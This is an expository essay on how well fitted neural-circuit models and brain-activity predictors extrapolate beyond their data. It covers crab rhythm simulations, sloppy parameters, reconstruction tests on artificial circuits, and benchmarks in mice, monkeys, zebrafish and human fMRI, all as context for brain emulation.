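The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, controls the muscles of a crustacean's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire one after another in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They prepared five or six versions of each neuron, with different densities of ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse. Then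 they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About 4 million of the circuits (20%) fired in the right order. About 450,000 (2.2%) also had realistic timing, judged against recordings from real lobsters. Some of these had almost identical rhythms but very different synapses and ion channels. A modeller who had recorded only the rhythm would have had no reason to prefer one to another, and could have found an acceptable circuit in about 45 random guesses.

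These were simulations, and real animals might have used only a small share of the possibilities. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) checked this in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons in different animals*. In one neuron of the ganglion, distinctive enough for researchers to find in every crab, three potassium currents varied two- to fourfold between animals.

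Heat affects some channels more than others, so it is a good way to test whether such hidden differences matter. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the crab's ganglion from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm became about four times faster, but each group of neurons still fired at almost exactly the same point in the cycle, so the hidden differences hardly affected the pattern over this range.

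Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) found in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* that the timing of the neurons varied much more between animals above 23°C than at moderate temperatures. When the ganglia got hot enough, they lost their rhythm altogether, then regained it when cooled. Crabs that had spent at least three weeks in cold water produced less regular rhythms at high temperatures than crabs from warm water, though the two groups were alike between 11°C and 23°C.

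A model fitted to one crab's rhythm at 11°C might therefore predict its pattern very well at 20°C but poorly at 28°C. Nothing in the recordings at 11°C would warn the modeller that 23°C is a limit. The agreement below 23°C probably exists because crabs live in water at those temperatures and natural selection has removed animals whose circuits fail there. By the same reasoning, models that fit one person equally well might make similar predictions about a mild fever but different ones about general anaesthesia.

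The crab results are a somewhat harsh test of fitting, because a rhythm is a coarse summary of what a circuit does. Recording every neuron's voltage or measuring the synapses directly would rule out many of the 450,000 circuits. But structure alone also leaves many parameters open, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Using both kinds of evidence, as researchers do when they train networks whose wiring comes from a connectome, should leave fewer open.

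### Loose parameters and firm predictions

A model can make some predictions accurately even when the data only loosely determine its parameters. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter with probability p when a spike arrives, and each release produces a response of size q. The average response is pq, which is 1 if p is 0.5 and q is 2, or if p is 0.8 and q is 1.25. A modeller who has measured only the average knows pq well but knows very little about p or q separately. The product is enough to predict the average response to another thousand spikes.

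A drug that makes release certain would double the first version's average response, from 1 to 2, but increase the second's by only a quarter. Choosing the wrong version was harmless without the drug, but would now produce a large error. The modeller could have avoided this error by looking at single spikes, because the first version fails to release half the time and the second only a fifth of the time.

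Large models have many such combinations of parameters. Modellers find them by calculating how quickly the fit worsens as they move in each direction, which may change many parameters at once. Near the best fit, moving a distance d in one of the principal directions worsens the fit by ½λd², where λ measures how sensitive the fit is to that direction. Physicists call a direction stiff if its λ is large, which means the data constrain it tightly, and sloppy if its λ is small. The uncertainty along a direction is proportional to 1/√λ, so a direction whose λ is a million times smaller than another's is a thousand times less certain.

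*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examines 17 published models, mostly of chemical networks in cells. In every model, the values of λ spanned many powers of ten, with no clear gap between the stiff and sloppy directions. Even large amounts of ideal data would often leave many parameters poorly determined.

Gutenkunst and colleagues still found such models useful. Fitting a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors left the individual parameters very uncertain, but the model gave tight predictions because these, like the fit, depended mainly on the stiff directions. Measuring each parameter separately would have given useful predictions only if the measurements were extremely precise and nearly complete. The researchers therefore advise modellers to concentrate on predictions and worry less about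 parameters.

This is the best reply to the crab experiments, but it is also awkward for the argument from correct parts, which relies on measuring the parts one by one. A builder doesn't need to know which of 450,000 circuits is the real one if they all lead to the same answer to her question. She can check this by simulating the new condition in a large sample of the circuits that fit her data. If the results differ, she learns, without an experiment on the brain, that her data don't settle the question.

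Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than she might think. The straight lines that fit the simple machine all give similar predictions at an effort of 20, and all are wrong. Running many models explores the uncertainty in their parameters but not the discrepancy they share. The check is more convincing when the models have different equations and were made by people with different ideas about what could be left out.

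Which directions are sloppy also depends on the experiment. In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) returned to the growth-factor model with 48 parameters and simulated many possible experiments, varying the doses of growth factors and the activity of particular genes. No single experiment could determine all the parameters accurately, but a well-chosen set of five could. A real cell would be harder, because here the model being fitted had also generated the data and so was correct by definition. Still, the results suggest that a few recordings under deliberately varied conditions are more useful than a very long recording under the usual ones.

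Experimenters can vary conditions quite freely in a fly, for example by heating it or silencing one type of cell, but they can do far less to a person. Much of the useful variation in a human record would therefore have to come from medical events that someone happened to record, such as a fever or an anaesthetic.

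## Reconstruction tests on artificial brains and circuits

A modeller who fits a circuit to recordings from an animal can't check it fully against the real circuit, because nobody knows the animal's complete wiring and parameters. Artificial circuits avoid this problem. One group of researchers builds a circuit in software, so they know its full structure and parameters. They then produce only the data that a neuroscientist could collect from a real brain, such as images of thin slices or recordings from a few neurons. A second group reconstructs the circuit from those data, and the two groups compare the reconstruction with the original. They can also run both as often as they like under inputs, temperatures or injuries that were absent from the data.

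Sandberg and Bostrom recommended tests of this kind in 2008 and called the manufactured data "phantom datasets". Their example was NETMORPH, a program that grows model neurons with realistic branches and connections. Researchers could cut the resulting tissue into virtual slices and test how well reconstruction software recovers the network. They also proposed a "gold standard" model, built at the highest possible resolution. Modellers would alter it a little at a time until its behaviour noticeably changed, to learn which details they could safely leave out.

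### A chip that runs video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers, as an artificial brain. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced every connection among its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on that map runs the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

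| Method | Result | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | One physical type, in different positions |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | None of the five published examples controls brightness directly |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | By-products of the computation |
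| Check whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. The transistors do simple jobs that any program may use, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this test that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

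These counts also show the danger of a narrow observed range. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of three games. A model that lacked one of the 1,565 apparently useless transistors would start all three correctly, but it might fail later in those games or on a fourth game.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concluded that neuroscientists may not understand the brain however much data they collect. For emulation, though, the simulated chip was a success. It was reconstructed from a wiring map, and it worked even though the analysis methods could not explain how. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that builders don't need to understand the whole system. But the simulation's builders already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and the builders of an emulated brain would not have that knowledge about its components.

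Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, which work in parallel and have far more inputs to each part. In other ways the chip should have been easier to study, because it has few parts and no randomness, and the researchers could record or remove anything they liked.

### Inferring connections from activity

Builders without a connectome might try to work out the connections from recorded activity. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, a 2019 preprint by Das and Fiete, tested this on simulated networks. Even sophisticated methods with large amounts of data from every neuron tended to report connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected.

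Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, which have no connection to each other. B and C will rise and fall together, and a good method for inferring connections from activity should attribute this to A. Das and Fiete found that methods don't fully do this when the model behind them differs from the real network. For example, say A's activity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and B and C each respond with A + A²/4 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35. A modeller who assumes linear responses can't fit the A² term using A alone. B contains the same term, so the best fit uses B to predict C. The fit gives the nonexistent connection from B to C a strength of about 0.5, the same as it gives the real connection from A to C. More data would make the modeller more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

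The fitted model would predict C's ordinary activity fairly well. But if someone silenced B, the model would predict a large change in C's activity, while the real C's activity would stay the same.

Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are...* (2020) describes how Das and Fiete varied the strength of all the connections in a network without changing its layout. False connections appeared in the inferred circuit when the real ones were strong, as they may be in circuits that hold memories. Such circuits generate much of their own activity, so their neurons are highly correlated.

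Das and Fiete also found a partial remedy. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains that experimenters could suppress the network with a simple input and record it shortly afterwards, while it is still far from its usual state. With enough of this data, even a simple correlation-based method could estimate the connections much better than a sophisticated method could from ordinary activity. The simulated experiments on the growth-factor model supported the same conclusion.

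### Teacher and student networks

A connectome shows builders how neurons are connected, but they still need to find out how each neuron responds to its inputs. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, investigated how much of a circuit's activity they could predict without measuring those responses directly. In their tests, a simulated network called the teacher stands in for the brain. A second network, the student, has the teacher's connections but not the parameters of its individual neurons, such as gains and biases. The researchers adjust the student until it matches the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then check its predictions for the rest.

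In a typical network of this kind, the activity r_i of neuron i moves towards

φ(g_i Σ_j J_ij r_j + b_i)

where J_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j, g_i is the gain, which sets how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and b_i is the bias, a constant added to that input. The function φ keeps the activity within limits. If there are 1,000 neurons and each receives 100 connections, the connectome supplies 100,000 of the numbers in this formula and leaves 2,000 to find.

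Those 2,000 can matter a lot. Suppose two neurons excite each other through connections of strength 1. If both gains are 0.9, a small burst of activity returns to the first neuron at 81% of its original size and soon dies out. If both gains are 1.1, it returns at 121% and keeps growing until φ limits it. Both circuits have the same connectome, but one falls silent and the other stays active. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, a 2026 paper, notes that, according to theoretical work, a wiring diagram often allows many kinds of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which kind occurs. A student with the connectome but no recordings would therefore be a poor guide to its teacher's activity.

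Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested several teachers, two of which had connections taken from fruit flies. One was a circuit that controls movement in the larva, and the other was the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. After training on a small number of recorded neurons, the students predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but students without the connectome failed to do so.

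How many neurons had to be recorded depended not on the total number of neurons but on the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. The fly's sense of direction, for example, is a single angle, however many neurons represent it. If a thousand neurons all follow that angle, recordings from a few of them can reveal it, and the connections help to determine what the others are doing. The theory also estimates which neurons are most useful to record.

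This is among the most encouraging results for emulation, because nobody could record every neuron in a human brain. But the dimensionality of a person's neural activity over years of life is presumably far higher than that of a fly's sense of direction, and it also depends on the conditions. The activity of two groups of neurons might rise and fall together throughout a month of recordings and then diverge during an illness. The number of recordings that was enough for the month could be too small for the illness, and nobody could tell this from the month's data.

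A model can predict activity well with the wrong parameters. Suppose a neuron's response is its gain multiplied by the sum of its input and its bias. For an input of 10, a gain of 2 and a bias of −5 produce a response of 10, and so do a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. If the input stays between 9.9 and 10.1, the two versions never differ by more than 0.1, which noise could easily hide. If the input rises to 20, the first responds with 30 and the second with 20. This is another case of degeneracy, and knowing the connectome doesn't remove it.

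The student in these tests also has an easier task than the builder of an emulation. It is given the correct connections and equations of the right form, so only the parameters can be wrong. Das and Fiete's results suggest caution about cases where the form is wrong too, and a real connectome would also contain mistakes.

### Agreement under new inputs

A student that predicts unrecorded neurons has passed a held-out test, but only under the conditions in which the other neurons were recorded. An emulation used outside its observed range also has to predict how the recorded neurons behave under new conditions.

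Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, found that a student can match its recordings with a different mechanism from its teacher's. Their students had no connectome and saw only part of the teacher's activity. In the simplest version, each network follows the rule

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + α A x(t−1) + noise

where x is the activity of all the neurons, A is the matrix of connections and α sets the size of a time step. If A multiplies a certain pattern of activity by λ, then without noise the pattern changes by a factor of 1 − α(1 − λ) at each step. When α is 0.1 and λ is 0, less than 1% of the pattern is left after 50 steps. When λ is 0.99, 95% is left. A network can use one very persistent pattern as a memory. Neuroscientists call this a line attractor, because the network can rest at any point along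 a line of states.

One of the teachers instead stored its memory by passing activity along a chain of patterns, each of which would have faded quickly without the others. The model fitted to part of this activity had a line attractor that the teacher lacked. Qian and colleagues scored line attractors by log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the durations of the two most persistent patterns. The false line attractor scored 6.13, so the first pattern lasted about 70 times as long as the second. A student whose teacher had a real line attractor scored 6.67, a ratio of about 100. Other neuroscientists have treated scores of around 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor, and have used fitted models to argue that line attractors underlie aggression and mating.

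This kind of mistake would matter most over longer periods. The teacher's memory lasts only until activity reaches the end of the chain, while a model with a line attractor would hold the memory much longer. A tester who compared them only over short periods might see no difference.

Qian and colleagues also proved that if a linear teacher's patterns don't feed into one another, a student with unlimited data can't make this error of acquiring patterns that last longer than the teacher's own. This result helps someone who knows the brain's circuits have this property, but data from a partial recording may not reveal whether they do.

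Adding biological detail to a model can improve its predictions under new conditions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard networks with spiking networks that have separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In a simulated dataset, some of these additions improved predictions of how the circuit responded when an experimenter disturbed it. The improvement came from what the modellers knew about the cortex before they saw the recordings. In further simulations, the fitted model's gradients could predict the effects of very small disturbances. Gradients measure how sensitive the model's behaviour is to a slight change in each neuron's activity. They are reliable only for small changes, so this success does not extend to large ones such as a seizure.

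### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, plans to turn reconstruction tests into a public competition. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* compares the plan to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that gave computer vision researchers a common test. Neuroscience has no equivalent, because no brain's structure and function are both fully known. According to Carboncopies (2025), no one has a validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

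The organisers grow virtual tissue with an extended version of NETMORPH, the program that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. They use the tissue to generate artificial electron microscope images. Entrants have to find the hidden circuit and reproduce what it does. The datasets gradually become more complicated, and the organisers explain the simplifications in each one.

The tests use three kinds of score. Structural similarity compares the reconstructed circuit with the original, dynamic similarity compares their activity, and behavioural success measures whether the reconstruction performs the original's function. All three are useful because a reconstruction can do well on one and badly on another. The counter that never goes above 1,000 would score perfectly on behaviour if every trial ended below that total, but comparing the structures would reveal the difference. A circuit with the wrong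 synapses might still produce the right rhythm, as many of the simulated lobster circuits did.

As of December 2025 the challenge had not launched, and Carboncopies reports no results in its description of it. Behavioural scores on inputs unlike any in the entrants' data would be the most informative about extrapolation. The organisers could easily generate such inputs and score the responses, since they can run the original circuit under any condition they choose. They could also ask entrants to predict where their reconstructions will fail. The ability to do this reliably would be more useful to the owner of an emulation than a slightly higher average score.

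Success may also require data that microscope images don't contain. At a Carboncopies workshop in February 2025, Kording argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially at a large scale, and that researchers may need molecular measurements.

### Detailed and simplified versions of one circuit

In the gold-standard approach, modellers start with a detailed model and test how much of it they can remove. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that comparing models at different resolutions might in some cases "prove" how much detail is enough.

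Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a large comparison of this kind in 2020. They built two models of the mouse's primary visual cortex with identical connections. One included neurons with branches and ion channels, while the other reduced every neuron to a single point. The two models produced similar distributions of firing rates, which is good evidence that the simpler neurons were adequate for predicting those rates. But the researchers had tuned the models to match recordings from mice, which would tend to make them agree under the recorded conditions. Similar firing rates are also a fairly coarse match, as the networks with different spike onsets showed.

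In a stricter test, modellers would tune the simplified version under ordinary conditions and then stop tuning it. They would raise the temperature in the detailed version, remove some of its cells or run it for much longer, make the corresponding change to the simplified version, and record where the two stopped agreeing. They could try thousands of conditions, including many that no one could ethically impose on an animal. The results would show where the simplified version is reliable, provided that the detailed version is itself right about those conditions.

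### Mechanisms that nobody included

An artificial circuit contains only the mechanisms its makers thought of. If they had built an artificial version of the breastfeeding circuit before anyone knew that its dendrites release chemicals, a reconstruction method that ignored this release could have recovered the artificial circuit perfectly and still failed on the real one. A larger artificial brain would not have helped, because all its neurons would have lacked the same mechanism.

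Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A method that can't recover a simple artificial circuit from clean and plentiful data is unlikely to recover a brain from worse data, though it might if it relies on some regularity that brains have and the circuit lacks. A success shows that the method works on circuits like the artificial one, but biological evidence is needed to determine how closely a real brain resembles that circuit.

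Organisers could make a test harder by adding an unfamiliar mechanism to the circuit without telling the entrants. For example, some neurons might affect their neighbours without synapses, or a connection might change only after several hours. Entrants would probably reconstruct such a circuit wrongly at first. The organisers could then see whether the entrants noticed that something was missing from their reconstructions, and how far outside the observed range the circuit had to go before they did.

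## Predicting recorded brain activity under new stimuli

Recordings from living brains can also expose errors caused by mechanisms that nobody has discovered. Research groups have run large-scale tests in mice, monkeys, zebrafish and people, fitting models to brain responses to one kind of stimulus and testing them on another. Some models still predicted responses well, while others lost most of their accuracy.

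### A model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. The mice's heads were fixed while they watched a screen, but they could run on a treadmill. Their neurons carried a protein that glows when the cell is active, and a microscope scanned the neurons six or seven times a second.

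The model is an artificial neural network with four modules. The perspective module uses the position of the mouse's pupil to work out how the picture fell on its retina. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of how alert the mouse is. The core does most of the work. It applies learned filters to recent frames of video and passes the results to a network with a memory, so its output also depends on what came earlier. This output is a stack of 512 maps, each showing where in the picture a particular feature is present. Finally, the readout chooses one location for each neuron and predicts the neuron's response as

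r = exp(h · w + b)

where h is the list of 512 feature values at that location, w is the neuron's own list of 512 weights, and b is a constant.

All the neurons share the core, so the researchers could train it on pooled data. They used more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to four new mice, using each mouse's responses to 4 to 76 minutes of natural video. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on the same four mice. They tested the models on unfamiliar natural videos and on five kinds of stimulus absent from all the training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots.

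As in the single-neuron competitions, the scores allow for each neuron's variability, and the maximum is 1. On natural video, models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to pass 0.65, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. On the striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with the other four new kinds of stimulus.

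The researchers also compared the model's estimates of individual neurons' preferences with measurements in three new mice. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons that the model rated as most selective, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. For the most selective 43%, the typical difference was 7 degrees. The model learned these preferences only from natural video, so its accuracy is good evidence that some of what it learned about the neurons also holds for other pictures.

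### What a correlation score leaves out

These scores are correlations between predicted and recorded responses, divided by a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. Experimenters estimate the ceiling by showing the same clip several times and averaging the responses. If the part of a neuron's response that repeats has variance S, the random part has variance σ², and there are n showings, the ceiling is

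CC_max = √( S / (S + σ²/n) )

Suppose the random part has ten times the variance of the repeatable part, and the mouse sees the clip ten times. The ceiling is then √(1/2), or about 0.71. A model whose predictions correlate with the averaged response at 0.46 scores 0.46/0.71, or 0.65, which means it accounts for about 42% (0.65²) of the repeatable variation. The scores are medians, so half the neurons score lower.

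Averaging removes everything that differs between showings, including any effect of the animal's attention or hunger. An emulation would have to reproduce those effects, but this score doesn't measure whether it does. When Wang and colleagues removed the modulation module, accuracy fell by only 2.8%, perhaps partly because averaging had already removed much of the variation that alertness could explain.

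A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted responses are the right size. If a neuron fires 10, 20 and 30 times in response to three pictures, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation. The researchers scored each kind of stimulus separately, so a model could predict three times the actual response to all flashing dots without lowering its score. In an emulation, the neurons receiving that output would get three times the proper input.

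The score also doesn't measure how neurons affect each other. In this model, the recorded neurons share a core but have no connections to each other, so silencing one would not affect the others. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, the model is a simulation of the visual cortex, and only intervention tests could show how closely its internal workings resemble the brain's.

### Cell types and wiring

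The model's weights contain some information about anatomy, though the researchers gave it none. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced the tissue and mapped about 500 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of it. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to these recordings and tried to predict each neuron's visual area and cell type from its 512 weights. A simple classifier predicted the correct area 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It got the cell type right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance, choosing from 11 types defined by cell shape.

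Cell type and recording noise both vary with depth in the cortex, so the classifier might only have learned to infer depth from the noise. The researchers checked this by giving it the depth directly, and the weights still improved its predictions of cell type. In a companion study, the weights also helped predict which neurons had synapses with each other, beyond what the closeness of their branches could explain.

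These results make it less likely that the weights are arbitrary numbers that happen to fit the recordings. But the results are statistical associations, and the classifier got the cell type wrong about two times in three. A model's weights can correlate with the wiring without the model using anything like that wiring to produce its predictions.

Like a person whose brain was scanned after death, the MICrONS mouse cannot be shown another picture, so anyone who wants to know how its neurons would have responded has to rely on the model. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* relies on it, and justifies doing so by the model's success with striped patches, noise and moving dots in other mice. This is reasonable, since the animals were of similar ages and did similar things in similar equipment. The builders of a human emulation could likewise test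 their methods on living volunteers, but people's histories differ much more than those of laboratory mice, and these differences are the reason for emulating a particular person.

### How new is a new stimulus?

A neuron in the visual cortex responds mainly to a small part of the picture. When the picture is a drifting striped patch, that part contains just a moving edge, and natural video contains many moving edges at every angle and speed. The patch may therefore give the neuron familiar input, even though the whole image doesn't look much like a video of a street. Predicting the neuron's response is still an achievement, but it may not be much of an extrapolation.

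Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, took the opposite approach and withheld part of the ordinary range. They showed seven monkeys 8,233 photographs and recorded from 640 electrodes, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. Their models predicted each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features from image-recognition networks. In one set of tests, the researchers fitted the models to the three quarters of the photographs with the lowest contrast and tested them on the rest. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature.

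The models scored only 20% to 66% as well on the test pictures as on photographs withheld at random, even though all the test pictures were ordinary photographs. These scores are squared correlations, and the correlations themselves fell less, to between 45% and 81% of their usual value. Part of the fall may also be a statistical effect of how the test pictures were chosen. In a random set of photographs, a model scores higher if it predicts that a neuron responds more strongly to high contrast than to low. If every test picture has high contrast, most of that gain disappears, even if the model's errors are no larger.

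Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the drop in performance from the pictures alone. For each test picture, they used the features of an image-recognition network to measure the distance to the most similar training picture. The models tended to do worse when the average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45.

This kind of warning would be useful to an emulation's operators because it requires no measurements from the original brain. However, a correlation of −0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, although Madan and colleagues call the distance a strong predictor. The distance also depends on which images the image-recognition network represents as similar. Photographs of a snake and a coiled rope might be close together in the network's representation but far apart in a monkey's.

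It isn't clear why the mouse models predicted responses to new stimuli so much better than the monkey models did. The studies differ in species, brain area, type of model and scoring method. Training data plausibly explain part of the difference, since the mouse models' 900 minutes of natural video cover a wide range of contrasts and movements, while Madan and colleagues deliberately left a gap in their training data.

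### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The mouse and monkey models predict responses from a picture. Forecasting models instead start from the brain's own recent activity, which is closer to how an emulation works. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides a public test of such forecasts. It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons throughout the brain of one six-day-old zebrafish, made over about two hours under nine kinds of visual display. The fish could move its tail but not its head, and in some displays the picture moved in response to the tail.

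A model must forecast each neuron's activity over the next 32 time steps, or about half a minute. It receives either the last 4 steps of activity or the last 256, which cover nearly four minutes. It can train on parts of eight displays, while the ninth, labelled TAXIS, appears only in the test. The score is the average absolute error.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple forecasts. The recent-average forecast assumes that each neuron will stay at the average level of its activity over a short period just before the forecast begins. The replay forecast uses each neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the same display. Most models beat both on average. But among models given only 4 steps of activity, 53 of 120 training runs beat the replay forecast at the end of the half minute. Models given 256 steps did better at that point.

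On the withheld display, TAXIS, a model that processed the raw video of the brain made the best forecasts one step ahead but had no advantage further ahead. Another model, TiDE, did badly. Its inputs included a description of the display, and the description of TAXIS was unlike any it had trained on. Given 256 steps of activity, TiDE had done about as well as the other leading models on the familiar displays, so those results did not reveal this weakness.

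The Time-Mix model forecast each neuron's activity from only that neuron's past activity. Given the longer stretch of activity, it did about as well as models that combined information from many neurons. Good forecasts over half a minute are therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how the neurons interact. Lueckmann and colleagues think the models may be underusing information from other neurons, and are mapping the same fish's synapses so that future models can include these connections.

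The scoring method also favours cautious forecasts over lifelike ones. Suppose a neuron is silent 90% of the time and has an activity of 1 otherwise. A forecast of permanent silence has an average absolute error of 0.1, while a forecast with the right proportion of activity, but at unrelated times, has an average error of 0.18. A faithful emulation that had diverged from the original through chaos would resemble the second forecast, so it would score worse than a forecast of permanent silence. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error describes the distribution of activity poorly, and suggest adding measures such as the strength of the activity at different frequencies.

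Nobody knows the noise ceiling for this fish, because its brain never passes through exactly the same state twice. We therefore can't tell how much of the remaining error a better model could remove. Each forecast also starts from real activity and ends within half a minute, whereas an emulation would have to continue from its own output indefinitely.

### Films unlike the training films

Researchers often measure activity across the whole human brain with functional MRI (fMRI), a coarse method that detects changes in blood oxygen several seconds after the neural activity. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) announced a competition to find models that predict fMRI responses to films and generalise well beyond their training data. The challenge used scans of four people. According to *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the training data covered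 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and 10 hours of four films, and teams had to predict the activity of 1,000 brain regions. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, explain that a further season of *Friends* tested the models on familiar material, while performance on six withheld films of other kinds decided the winner.

*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry from a field of 263 teams. The entry passes a film's pictures, sound and transcript through three large networks that other developers had trained, then learns to predict each viewer's brain activity from the resulting features. Its scores are correlations that have not been corrected for noise.

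| Test material | Average score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* (animated) | 0.245 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (animated) | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* (nature documentary) | 0.189 |
| Charlie Chaplin (silent, black and white) | 0.169 |

The average correlation for the six films was 0.215, a third lower than for *Friends*. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the correlation, so it fell by more than half. The next four teams all scored between 0.205 and 0.210 on the films, so the choice among the leading models made much less difference than the change of material.

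It is a little surprising that TRIBE did better on *Princess Mononoke* than on *Planet Earth*, since the training films included a BBC nature documentary but no animation. Either our sense of which films are alike is a poor guide to how well the model will predict responses to them, or people's brains respond less consistently to nature documentaries. We can't tell which from the published scores, because D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling only from two of the training films, which each person had watched twice. If the new films have lower ceilings, TRIBE's predictions worsened less than the raw scores suggest.

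After correction with that ceiling, TRIBE's correlation averaged 0.54 across the brain. The share of explainable variance is the square of the correlation, so it should be nearer 30%, although the researchers give it as 54%. The model did best in areas that process sound and language, where it came close to the ceiling.

TRIBE's pretrained language and video networks were also better prepared for the new films than the part that learned from brain scans. The language network may well have trained on text about *Pulp Fiction*, and the video network had probably processed many films before it was used to predict brain activity. Only the conversion from these networks' features to brain activity had to extrapolate. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) suggests that such pretraining helps. When researchers withheld every picture of a concept from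 a person's training data, programs that reconstruct pictures from brain scans became much worse at reconstructing that concept. Models that use a pretrained visual network to predict scans from pictures lost far less accuracy. An emulation would have no similar outside source from which to learn the rare parts of a person's character.

### Predictions for new people

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) extends these tests to new people with a larger successor, TRIBE v2. The model was trained on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested on 695 others from four separate studies. Without retraining, it predicted each group's average response better than most members' own scans did. In the study with the clearest scans, its correlation with the group average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median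 participant.

This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because an individual's scan contains noise that a model's prediction doesn't. The group average also leaves out most of what makes each person's brain different. *RABBiT* (2026), which covers a newer model of responses to speech, compares TRIBE v2's predictions with a ceiling calculated from the agreement between listeners. Such a ceiling treats everything peculiar to one listener as noise, so a model could reach it without any information about a particular person. A result more relevant to emulation is that TRIBE v2 improved when the researchers adjusted it with up to an hour of each new person's data. It then predicted that person's scans two to four times as well as a simpler model trained only on that person's data.

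D'Ascoli and colleagues also used TRIBE v2 to simulate classic experiments in which participants see briefly flashed pictures or hear isolated sentences. The model predicted stronger activity for faces, places, bodies and written words in the areas where real experiments find it. These results are well known, and the comparison is fairly coarse because it only covers which areas respond more. But the model had learned mainly from films and speech, and nobody had programmed the results into it.

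Others already rely on the model further outside its range. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses it to produce artificial scans for still photographs by presenting each one as a motionless three-second video. The paper describes this as significantly out-of-distribution, since all the training videos contained natural motion.

### New pictures in an unchanged brain

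All these tests change the brain's input, but they change its internal state no more than watching a screen does. The animals and people were awake and had intact brains, and no one gave them a drug to test whether the model could predict its effects. The longest recordings cover only a few days' worth of viewing.

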